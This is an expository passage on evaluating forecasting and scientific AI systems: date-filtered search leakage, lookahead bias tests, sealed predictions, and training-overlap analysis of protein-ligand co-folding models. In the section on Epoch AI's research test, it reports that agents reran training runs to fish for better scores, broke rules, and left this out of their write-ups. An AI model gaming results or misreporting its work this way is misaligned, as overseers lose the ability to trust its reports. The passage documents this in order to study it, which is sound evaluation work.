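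A model may know about events after its stated cutoff. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. It could have guessed, because newspapers had already discussed a November visit. But developers may also train a model on user feedback collected after the main training data ends. A developer's standing instructions to a model can also contain later facts. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff.

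### An audit of date-filtered search

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date filters fail. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo, with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question from each engine. A language model graded every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (directly reveals the answer). They counted a grade of 3 or more as major leakage.

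| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages containing later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with major leakage on at least one page | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with the answer on at least one page | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The grades are approximate. They matched human grades exactly on 76% of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Leaks were more common for older questions, as expected if pages accumulate updates. On Google, 46% of pages for 2021 questions contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025 questions.

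The leaking pages included a missile database updated for years after the cutoff, and a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. A page can also leak information by omission. For a question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search found a timeline of US-Iran relations up to 2025 that did not mention a war.

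El Lahib and colleagues measured how leakage affects forecasts by giving a model different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025, after the model's cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only leak-free pages, and 0.108 with only pages that had major leakage (the paper's abstract gives 0.10). This drop probably overstates the usual effect, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer and gave the model about five leaky pages on their own, whereas an agent would find them among dozens of others.

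Chai and colleagues measured how access to later information and answers affects the scores of agents that do their own searches. Five models answered 61 questions from past FutureX rounds, both with unrestricted web access and with a filter that removed this material. The filter reduced their scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Without the filter, GPT-5.4 gave Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026 as $249.41 in all three attempts. With it, the model's answers were $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40.

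### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a model may already know the outcome, the simplest remedy is to tell it to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this by telling nine models to answer 477 Metaculus questions using only knowledge from before January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before all the models' training cutoffs, and 276 had resolved after them. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions over the newer ones. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because knowledge of widely reported events is harder to suppress.

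Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference. Reading their reasoning would not have exposed the problem, since an automated check found no reference to later events in over 98% of it. Models trained to reason referred to later events least often, yet they kept a larger advantage on the older questions than other models did (0.097 versus 0.067 in Brier score).

Human forecasters scored almost the same on both groups of questions (0.232 and 0.243), which suggests that the newer questions weren't much harder. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on them, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions from after both models' cutoffs.

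Rewording the prompt may help somewhat. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found both potential and limits in such instructions, and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports better results with prompts based on recall. But those results are better only in comparison with other prompts, so they do not show that a prompted model forecasts like one that lacks the knowledge.

### Tests for lookahead bias

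Economists call it lookahead bias when a forecast benefits from later information, and they have developed ways to detect it. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* tests for this bias using events that nobody could have predicted from the information supplied. For example, if a model is given a company's earnings call from early 2019 and lists a pandemic among the company's main risks, it is probably using later knowledge. The paper finds lookahead bias when models predict risk factors from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies.

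Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, ask about an outcome without giving the model anything to reason from:

1. Give the model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. Allow "unknown" as an answer.
2. Read off the probabilities the model assigns to the three answers. The sum for "up" and "down" measures how strongly it recalls the outcome.
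3. Produce the real forecasts from news or other text, and check whether they are more accurate where recall is stronger.

In July 2020, Kodak announced a large government loan, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, ticker and date, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up". Its average recall was well above zero for the years in its training data and fell almost to zero after its cutoff in December 2023.

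Using this test, Gao and colleagues found lookahead bias in forecasts of share prices from news headlines. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the link between forecast and return was about 32% stronger. For forecasts of company investment, the link was about 12% stronger. One objection is that models best remember widely reported events, and headlines about those events may be more informative anyway. Gao and colleagues found no significant effect after the training cutoff, which supports their interpretation. But recall is close to zero for nearly all those dates, and with so little variation an effect would be hard to detect.

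### A buffer after the release date

The simplest remedy is to use only events that happened after the model's release, which it cannot have trained on unless its developer has updated it since. If this leaves too few questions, Paleka and colleagues suggest using events from at least a few months after the model's stated training cutoff. Neither rule helps if the developer's standing instructions to the model contain later facts.

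The buffer has to suit every model in the comparison. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They discarded questions that resolved in the first half of 2025 and treated later ones as unknown to all the models. But their list of training cutoffs gives July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 for three of the four Claude models, so those models may have seen some of the answers. The list must also contain an error, because it puts one model's cutoff a month after its release.

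Wang and colleagues set their forecast date at 1 July 2026, after the stated cutoffs of the models they tested, but most of the models were released after that date. To check whether the models had learned the outcomes in training, they ran them without search. They used a version of the Brier score on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The best model scored 55, and they concluded that none of the models appeared to have learned the outcomes. But the check is not very sensitive, because a model that forecast 19% of the questions perfectly and gave 50% for the rest would also score 55.

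### Archives and replay environments

An evaluator can replace the live web with a frozen archive of pages saved before the outcome. FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 pages per question while the question is still open, and its agents later search only those pages. This prevents updated pages from revealing the answer, but someone has to collect the pages in advance, and the agents cannot find any page that wasn't saved. According to Wang and colleagues, FutureSearch's system also uses a current Google search to rank results, so later events can still affect their order.

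With a general news archive, researchers don't have to plan for particular questions. *FutureSim* (2026) replays events in order using 7.36 million news articles. Its agents have no web access and can open only articles from on or before the simulated date. Wang and colleagues built an archive of about 20 million news pages and rank them with a word-matching formula that uses only text from before the forecast date. But news archives lack many company and government pages, and agents restricted to Wang and colleagues' archive gained less on questions about technology, health and culture.

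Filtering the live web gives agents more to read, but filters make mistakes. Chai and colleagues give language models the correct answer and have them block pages that reveal it. In a sample of 150 page visits, the filter blocked all 41 that leaked the answer, but also 14 that were safe. One of the safe pages was a set of Oscar predictions from two days before the nominations, which correctly included the film. Such a filter can remove correct forecasts and leave incorrect ones, so what the agent reads depends on the outcome.

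Wang and colleagues therefore use a reviewer that is shown neither the question nor the answer and judges only whether a page's text was public by the cutoff date. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more careful second review of 3,087 pages found 14 (0.5%) that had passed but contained later information. If such mistakes were independent, an agent that read 100 pages would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one. The effect on scores is probably much smaller than that chance suggests, because most later information does not reveal an answer.

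Chai and colleagues also report that scores in their filtered environment correlated at 0.92 with live FutureX scores. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to 11 runs of five methods and one week of live questions.

### Models trained only on older text

Developers can also train a model from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small models this way, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They confirmed the cutoffs by measuring how well each model predicts text from different years. The trend across years reverses at the model's cutoff.

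They also used these models to estimate the size of lookahead bias. Each model classified share-price headlines from the year after its cutoff as good, bad or neutral. A one-standard-deviation increase in this signal was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the latest model classified the headlines from all years, the increase was 0.330 points. Knowledge of later years therefore made the signal look about 17% stronger.

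Each training run took about 2,000 hours of processor time, and the resulting models are weak. The 2024 model scored 23.7% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. Researchers can use such models to show that lookahead bias exists, but not to measure how well a leading model would have forecast the same events. The models may also still reflect some later influence, because recent language models selected and reworded the documents for the final stage of training. To limit this, Yan and colleagues restricted the rewording to words from the source document and a list of common function words.

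### Sealed predictions

A live test is more convincing if outsiders can verify when the forecaster made the predictions. A dated public post is enough, but it lets competitors copy them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use a cryptographic commitment to keep the predictions secret until the deadline:

1. The forecaster combines the predictions with a long random number and calculates a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the input changes.
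2. Before the deadline, the forecaster publishes the hash on a blockchain, a shared public record that nobody can quietly edit.
3. After the deadline, the forecaster reveals the predictions and the random number. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

Without the random number, a competitor could work out a single forecast by hashing all 10,001 probabilities the system allows and looking for a match.

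Sealing proves that the predictions existed by a certain time and have not changed, but not that the AI system made them without human help or that nobody knew the outcome yet. It also does not prevent selective reporting. Someone could seal all 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions under different names and reveal only the one that was entirely correct. Organisers should register entrants in advance and count unrevealed predictions as failures.

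Researchers can similarly lock the questions in a backtest. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) saves each question, with its cutoff date and source, before anyone consults later literature. Any edit creates a new version, so a question cannot gradually change to fit what happened.

### Auditing someone else's backtest

1. For each model, compare the release date and stated cutoff with the earliest outcome in the test. One boundary for several models must come after the latest cutoff, not the earliest.
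2. Find out who wrote the questions, when, and from what sources. Look for dated copies from before the outcomes.
3. Check that every possible answer to each question could have been confirmed by the time of the test.
4. Look for a baseline that sees only the wording of the questions. If it does well, the wording gives away answers.
5. Find out how the system searched. If a search engine's date filter was the only protection, assume that answers leaked.
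6. If there was an archive, ask when someone saved the pages and whether a current search engine ranked them. If there was a filter, ask whether it knew the answers and how often it missed leaks in a hand-checked sample.
7. Disregard results on events before the cutoff if the only safeguard was an instruction to ignore them, however clean the written reasoning looks.
8. Compare scores before and after each model's cutoff, and look for a recall test like the one by Gao and colleagues.
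9. Read the search logs for the most accurate answers. An exact share price is more likely to come from a web page than from a forecast.

### How much a 10% leak raises the score

Let a be the system's accuracy on questions that do not leak, and f the share of questions that do. If it gets every leaked question right, its apparent accuracy is

(1 − f)a + f = a + f(1 − a).

If the system's true accuracy is 60% and the answers to 10% of the questions leak, its apparent accuracy is 64%. The rise is only 4 points because the system would have got most of the leaked questions right anyway.

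If a fraction f of the questions are leaked, the apparent Brier score is (1 − f)B + fL, where B is the score on clean questions and L is the score on leaked ones. The table uses B = 0.242 from the audit by El Lahib and colleagues. One column uses L = 0.108, their result with leaky pages, and the other assumes the system copies every leaked answer with complete confidence, so L = 0. The last row sets f to 41%, the share of questions for which Google returned a page with the answer.

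| Share of questions that leak | Apparent accuracy | Apparent Brier score, L = 0.108 | Apparent Brier score, L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| 10% | 64% | 0.229 | 0.218 |
| 41% | 76% | 0.187 | 0.143 |

The change from 0.242 to 0.229 matters because forecasting systems often differ by about that much. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the system's real advantage over that is 0.008. With a 10% leak, the advantage appears to be 0.021, or 0.032 if the system copies the leaked answers with complete confidence.

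A leak can also reverse a ranking. A system with a true score of 0.21 that copies the answers to the leaked 10% of questions will score 0.189 and appear to beat a system with a true score of 0.20 that found no leaks. To allow for this, a reader can divide a reported score by 1 − f, where f is the suspected leaked fraction, to get the worst score the system could have had on the clean questions. With a reported score of 0.20 and a suspected leak of 10%, the worst possible score is 0.222.

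## Testing in domains the training data hardly covers

A test item can be newer than a model's training data and still closely resemble something in it. Suppose that in 2015 a laboratory published the structure of a protein with a drug molecule attached, and in 2024 another laboratory published the structure of the same protein with a nearly identical molecule. A model with a 2021 knowledge cutoff cannot have trained on the 2024 structure, but it can predict that structure well by reproducing the older one. The result is a poor guide to how the model would do on a protein or molecule unlike anything in its training data.

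Evaluators look at training overlap, which is how closely the test items resemble the material a system trained on. If they know the overlap for each item, they can check whether the system still works when it has no similar training examples to copy.

### Measures of training overlap

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Searches the training text for long runs of words that also occur in the test item | Paraphrases and translations |
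| Embedding distance | A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists | Whether the similar text contains the answer |
| Sequence identity | Lines up two proteins and counts the positions with the same amino acid | Distant relatives that have the same shape |
| Fingerprint similarity | Lists the chemical features of two molecules and divides the number they share by the number in either | Molecules that look different but bind in the same way |
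| Structure similarity | Superimposes two three-dimensional structures and measures how far they coincide | Relatives that the software fails to line up |

Developers of language models often use text matching to check whether test items overlap with the training data. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 in 2020, for example, it looked for runs of 13 words that a test item shared with the training text. For the test question "Which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars?", text matching would miss the sentence "Mars has thin air that is about 95% carbon dioxide", which answers the question but shares no two consecutive words with it. It would flag the question "Which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Earth?", which shares nine of its ten words with the test question but has a different answer.

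Comparing embeddings would probably find the sentence about carbon dioxide. The usual measure of similarity between two lists of numbers, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. But the questions about Mars and Earth would also score close to 1. No cosine threshold separates texts that reveal the answer from those that don't, so the evaluator has to read a sample of the closest pairs.

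Standard similarity measures for proteins and drug molecules can also miss a great deal. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, studied how well co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 place a small molecule (the ligand) in a protein. Developers often treat a test protein as new if it shares less than 40% of its sequence with every training protein, but Škrinjar and colleagues found many pairs below that threshold with the same fold, binding pocket and way of binding. They found a similar problem with fingerprints, which describe molecules by their structural features. If two molecules have 40 features each and share 30, their fingerprint similarity is 30/(40 + 40 − 30) = 0.6. This is well below the 0.85 threshold that AlphaFold 3's developers used, yet such molecules can sit in the same pocket in almost the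 same position.

Škrinjar and colleagues therefore calculate similarity by multiplying the overlap between the two ligands, in shape and chemical features once superimposed, by the share of the test pocket that lines up with the training pocket. If the ligand overlap is 0.8 but only half the pocket lines up, the similarity is 0.4, or 40 on their scale of 0 to 100. A training structure scores highly only if it has a similar ligand in a similar position in a similar pocket.

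This measure requires the true structure of the test item, so nobody can use it to decide in advance which predictions to trust. It leaves out training structures in which a long peptide or a piece of DNA binds the way the small molecule does. It is also based only on the closest match, so an item with one near match in the training data gets the same score as an item with a hundred.

### Plotting accuracy against overlap

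1. Choose a measure that captures what the system could copy, before seeing any scores.
2. For each test item, find the most similar item in the training data and record the similarity.
3. Sort the test items into bins by similarity, with enough items in the lowest bin for a usable estimate.
4. Plot the system's accuracy in each bin, with error bars.
5. Run a control on the same items, ideally a method that did not learn from the same data. If its accuracy also falls towards the low end, the unfamiliar items are partly just harder.
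6. Weight each bin by its share of the cases that users will bring, and add up the results to estimate accuracy in use.

Here is an invented example:

| | Low overlap | Medium overlap | High overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's accuracy | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Control's accuracy | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Share of the benchmark | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Share of one company's cases | 60% | 30% | 10% |

The system loses 50 points between high and low overlap, while the control loses 10. Something other than difficulty must therefore explain about 40 points of the system's drop, and the obvious candidate is dependence on similar training examples. The system scores 69% on the benchmark overall, but the company should expect about 41%.

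A flat line is harder to interpret. The system may generalise well, but the line will also be flat if the measure does not capture the resemblance that matters, or if all the test items are about equally familiar.

### The CASP contests

Biologists have run blind tests of protein structure prediction since 1994, in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined or will soon determine, but have not published. Teams receive each protein's amino acid sequence and submit a predicted structure. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures.

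CASP also sorts its targets by how closely they resemble known structures. Many have a template, a related protein whose structure is already in the public Protein Data Bank (PDB), and some have no recognisable template. In 2020 the AI model AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on all targets and 87.0 on the hardest group, which lacked templates. This small drop was good evidence that the model did not depend on having seen a similar structure.

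AlphaFold 2 compares a protein with related sequences from other organisms, because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together over evolution. Škrinjar and colleagues attribute its success on unfamiliar structures to this evolutionary record, which spans billions of sequences. They note that it does worse on "orphan" proteins, which have too few known relatives for the comparison.

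Nothing comparable exists for drug molecules, and CASP has been less informative about them. It added protein–ligand complexes as a pilot in 2022. For the next round, the organisers obtained only a few unreleased complexes from pharmaceutical companies, very similar structures were already in the PDB, and most deep-learning methods did not take part. Methods that copied from those similar structures often did as well as AlphaFold 3 on the targets where the two were compared.

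### Runs N' Poses

Škrinjar and colleagues built a larger test, Runs N' Poses. It contains 2,600 protein–ligand structures that entered the PDB between 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of the models they tested, and January 2025. They kept only structures from good-quality X-ray measurements and removed near duplicates within the set. Four models (AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1) each made 25 predictions per structure from the same input sequences. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand's atoms were typically less than 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) from their true positions and the model reproduced the contacts between ligand and protein.

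All four models did worse as similarity to the training data fell. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven models on the same benchmark, using fingerprint similarity. The models' top predictions were right for 80.8% of cases in the tenth with the most familiar ligands and 24.9% in the tenth with the least familiar.

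A date split alone would have hidden most of this, because 75% of the ligands scored above 50 for similarity even though every structure was newer than the training data. In PoseBusters, a benchmark that developers commonly use, 87% of the complexes scored above 50. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page lists a version of the set that excludes the most common ligands. In that version, 76 of 2,073 systems fall in the lowest similarity bin (0 to 20), so a model whose success rate in that bin dropped from 30% to zero would lose about one percentage point of its overall success rate.

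To check whether the unfamiliar cases were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues ran a physics-based docking program and gave it the true shape of the protein and the location of the pocket. It did about equally well at all levels of similarity, so the low-similarity molecules are not unusually hard to place. When the program used the protein shape that AlphaFold 3 had predicted, its success again depended on similarity. The models therefore fail partly because they get the details of the pocket's shape wrong.

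Another baseline copied the ligand's position from the most similar training structure and adjusted it slightly to fit. It came close to AlphaFold 3 in the high bins, especially when only the ligand's position counted. The baseline had an unrealistic advantage because choosing the most similar training structure requires knowing the answer. Still, its success shows that a model could do well on familiar cases by copying.

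The models usually found the right pocket, even in unfamiliar cases. In the bin from 30 to 40, test proteins on average shared more than 60% of their sequence and 80% of their pocket with the closest training structure. The main difference was how the ligand sat in the pocket. The successes in the lowest bins came mostly from common biological molecules and their close relatives, which appear in many different proteins in the training data.

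Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than Boltz-1. Škrinjar and colleagues tested both on structures newer than either model's cutoff and found that Boltz-2 was not noticeably better at a given level of similarity to the training data. The extra entries did move more of the test cases into the high-similarity bins, where models usually succeed.

### Newer models and a conflicting result

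Later models have improved on these results to differing degrees. According to *We Still Haven't Found What I'm Looking For*, a review of two releases, the proprietary model PEARL did better than its predecessors on Runs N' Poses, but PEARL and an early version of OpenFold3 both still lost accuracy as similarity to the training data fell. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) compared four models on 90 ligands from the lowest similarity bin. AlphaFold 3 predicted 26 correctly, ESMFold2 25, Protenix 19 and OpenDDE 14. The paper's proposed method raised ESMFold2 to 26, Protenix to 23 and OpenDDE to 22.

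Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, reports a much larger gain. In the lowest bin, its system IsoDDE had a success rate of 50%, against 23.3% for AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3's rate on the 90 ligands was 28.9%, so results for this bin depend noticeably on which cases an evaluator includes. The choice of cases could easily produce a difference of five points, but probably not one of 27 points.

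Kim and colleagues found no such dependence on similarity when they tested predictions against 489 usable, previously undisclosed crystal structures of ligands bound to the coronavirus protein described earlier. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and docking placed 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely a ligand resembled its nearest relative in the training data, and it placed some very dissimilar ligands to within 1 ångström.

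The two findings conflict less than they appear to. All 489 ligands bind in one pocket of one protein, and public databases already held up to 326 of the laboratory's earlier molecules for that protein before the models' cutoffs. Kim and colleagues compared the molecules by chemical structure, not by position in the pocket. A chemically new ligand that forms the usual contacts could therefore score low on their similarity measures and high on the one from Runs N' Poses. Their result supports using these models for new molecules on a well-studied protein, a common task in drug discovery, but not for a pocket or a way of binding that the training data lack.

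### When the training data are secret

Outsiders cannot calculate the true overlap between IsoDDE's training data and Runs N' Poses. In Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'*, Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals points out that Isomorphic's report followed extensive efforts to access drug companies' private structures, so nobody outside the company knows how much those structures contributed. An Isomorphic director says the company uses public data, synthetic data and sources that it tries to license. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because Corso's team is getting large improvements from public data.

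When a model's training data is secret, an evaluator can still measure how much the test cases overlap with the public data the model probably used. This gives a minimum, since private data can only add closer matches. A high score on the cases with the least measured overlap is therefore weaker evidence that the model generalizes than it would be if the training data were public. A low score on those cases is still informative, because extra data would normally have helped.

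The safest test items are new ones from a source that has shared none of its data. A company could use measurements from its own laboratory, as Kim and colleagues did, after confirming that it never gave the measurements to the developer under a data-sharing agreement.

Evaluators can also alter familiar items so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Kim et al. and Škrinjar et al. both describe a study that changed amino acids in binding pockets, in some cases filling the space where the ligand normally sits. Co-folding models often still put the ligand there, with high confidence. Evaluators could test a language model similarly by changing a number or a condition in a well-known problem and checking whether the model still gives the original answer. This requires no access to the training data, but it detects copying only when the model repeats the original answer despite the change.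 A model that passes could still be relying on similar examples in less obvious ways.

### A training method the models had not seen

New research is another kind of unfamiliar material, because a new method has no published answer until someone invents it. The research group Epoch AI used this to test whether AI agents can do AI research, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results. The agents had to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

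Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the gain from SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even this seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

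The agents' own reports would have given a different impression. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 called its reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints" in its working notes but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up at all. Epoch found the reruns only by going through the agents' work.

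While Epoch was finishing the study, developers released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both models did better than the earlier ones, and Astra scored highest with a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Astra did not credit the method, but it had searched the supplied code for the term "SDPO". Owen and Bye attribute most of Astra's score to memorisation. The comparison cannot show how much memorisation contributed, because the newer models may also be better at research.

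A cleaner comparison would test one model with and without the answer. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model still did not match the original result. The agents were therefore held back both by missing knowledge and by trouble carrying out an idea they had been given. These tests all concern a single invention, and an agent that fails to rediscover one method might find another. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* instead used the questions from two unpublished papers and had their authors grade the agents' answers.

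### Whether unfamiliar cases separate the models

Unfamiliar cases might also help reveal errors that models share. If two models agree because both learned the same answer from the same source, they should disagree more on questions that no source answers. This works only if they then guess independently. The table shows three simple situations in which two models answer yes-or-no questions.

| Situation | Each model is right | The models agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
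|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, both copy one source | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar questions, independent guesses | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| Unfamiliar questions, same rule of thumb | 60% | 100% | 40% |

If the two models guess independently, they agree on only 52% of the questions, so users can tell that something is wrong. If both models apply the same rule of thumb, they keep agreeing, and users have no sign that 40% of the answers are wrong.

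There is some evidence that predictions diverge where relevant training data is sparse. Boltz-2 and a simpler model agreed only for the protein whose compounds had close relatives in the PDB. A single model's repeated predictions can also diverge in such cases. For Runs N' Poses cases with similarity below 50, Broster and colleagues found that the median distance between a model's 25 predictions was 0.24 ångströms when all were right and 1.78 ångströms when none were.

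Broster and colleagues found that agreement among the 25 predictions was a better guide to accuracy than similarity was. Agreement ranked a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen wrong one 86.6% of the time, compared with 77.1% for similarity. In cases with high agreement but low similarity, 82.4% of the top predictions were right, compared with 30.7% in cases with low agreement but high similarity. However, all 25 predictions come from one model and share its biases, so these results do not show that different models make independent errors. Broster and colleagues also caution that a model's predictions can agree on a wrong answer.

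Different models sometimes give the same wrong answer where data are scarce. Most drugs bind at a protein's main working site, but allosteric drugs bind elsewhere. The PDB contains hundreds of structures with drugs bound at the main site and only a few with allosteric drugs. *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For* describes a study by Eva Nittinger and coworkers at AstraZeneca, in which Boltz-1, RoseTTAFold and NeuralPLexer all had trouble with allosteric ligands. The review's author repeated the work with Boltz-2 and got similar results. Most of the ligands ended up in the main site, typically 10 to 20 ångströms from where they belong. Nobody has firmly established the cause, but a bias toward the most common site would explain it.

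For the coronavirus protein, AlphaFold 3 similarly tended to predict the usual arrangement. Some ligands change the protein's shape, but AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted only 4 of 19 cases in which part of the backbone twists and none of 20 in which a loop swings open. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 also tended to misplace the same ligands on this protein, even though the ligands' structures were new to both.

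Models can also make the same mistake on cases that resemble their training data. For one ligand in Runs N' Poses, every model predicted the mirror image of a chemical group's correct arrangement, even though the input specified the correct one. Škrinjar and colleagues suggest that the models may have reproduced the arrangement of a similar group in the closest training structure.

New cases remove the shared errors that come from remembering particular answers, but they leave general habits in place and can even increase their influence. To see which matters more, an evaluator can calculate the correlation between models' errors separately for each level of overlap with the training data. If the correlation is high for familiar items and low for unfamiliar ones, memory is the likelier cause. If it stays high throughout, a common habit is likelier. Škrinjar and colleagues have published the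 accuracy of every prediction from their four models, so anyone can do this calculation for Runs N' Poses.

### Limits of novelty as a test

A system may fail on unfamiliar items because it lacks information rather than because it has learned something false. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested co-folding models on 50 proteins from families with little public data and 50 from families with plenty. Without related sequences as input, Boltz-2 placed the ligand correctly for 2% of the first group and 66% of the second. With related sequences, its success rate rose to 46% on the first group and stayed at 66% on the second. Much of the failure was therefore due to missing input that a user could have supplied. *MIRAGE* did not vary the training data, so it cannot show how much additional training examples would have helped.

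Unfamiliar items can also differ from familiar ones in ways that favour one method. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* tested both approaches on complexes with low training overlap. All the co-folding methods did much worse than on an older benchmark, while the docking program HADDOCK did much better, producing a high-quality first prediction for 73.7% of the complexes. But in this test HADDOCK did not have to account for how a protein changes shape when it binds, so its improvement does not show that docking handles novelty better in practice.

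Success in one new domain may not carry over to another. AlphaFold 2 did well on proteins without templates because it could use the evolutionary record, which contains little about synthetic drug molecules. A company that took the 2020 CASP results as proof that the model had learned general molecular physics would have expected too much of AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar ligands. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found that co-folding models generally beat docking but struggled with new binding positions.

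A domain also stops being new to later models once its answers are public. The SDPO test lost much of its value for new models within months. Of the 2,600 structures in Runs N' Poses, only 1,028 are newer than Boltz-2's training cutoff, and the difficult bins have shrunk the most. A model trained on everything in the PDB up to early 2025 could have memorised the whole set.

### Choosing a domain

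The evaluator should first measure how closely the cases in which people will use the system resemble the training data. If a company will mostly design variants of known compounds for a well-studied protein, a test on exotic proteins would underrate the system. Škrinjar and colleagues point out that series of closely related molecules are very important in drug discovery, even though they add redundancy to a benchmark. If the company is looking for the first drug against a new protein, the lowest-similarity bins of Runs N' Poses are more relevant than the overall score.

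It also helps to decide which part of a test should be new. Pairing a familiar molecule with an unfamiliar protein tests something different from the reverse, and if both are unfamiliar, the evaluator can't tell which caused a failure. For a language model, the choice might be between new facts about a well-known subject and a subject with little published text.

Training data may cover a subject that seems obscure. The best model did well on Colombian law, for example, so the evaluator should measure a subject's overlap with the training data instead of judging it by how specialised the subject seems. The domain also needs reliably measurable outcomes, which may rule out a poorly understood protein with no dependable assay.

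The evaluator should include some familiar cases for comparison and keep some new cases unpublished for testing later models. A steady supply of new measurements makes it easier to hold cases back. The OpenBind project, led by Oxford University and the Diamond Light Source, aims to produce 500,000 X-ray structures in five years. If its organisers held back part of each batch until developers had submitted their predictions, the project could supply both training data and tests.

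## Scoring the predictions: baselines and sample size

Once the outcomes are known, the evaluator has to work out whether the system did better than a simpler forecast would have, and whether the difference is larger than luck could explain.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe, and strictly proper if doing so always worsens it.

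Some natural rules fail this test. Suppose the score is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and an event has a true probability of 0.7. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42, but a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, is not strictly proper either, as Paleka and colleagues point out, because it gives 51% and 99% the same credit.

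The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score. In the version where lower is better, the logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The two rules treat confident mistakes very differently. Here are the scores when an event does not happen:

| Forecast that it would happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
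| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

If a system says 99% when the true probability is 90%, its overconfidence raises its expected Brier score by 9%, from 0.090 to 0.098, and its expected logarithmic score by 44%, from 0.33 to 0.47.

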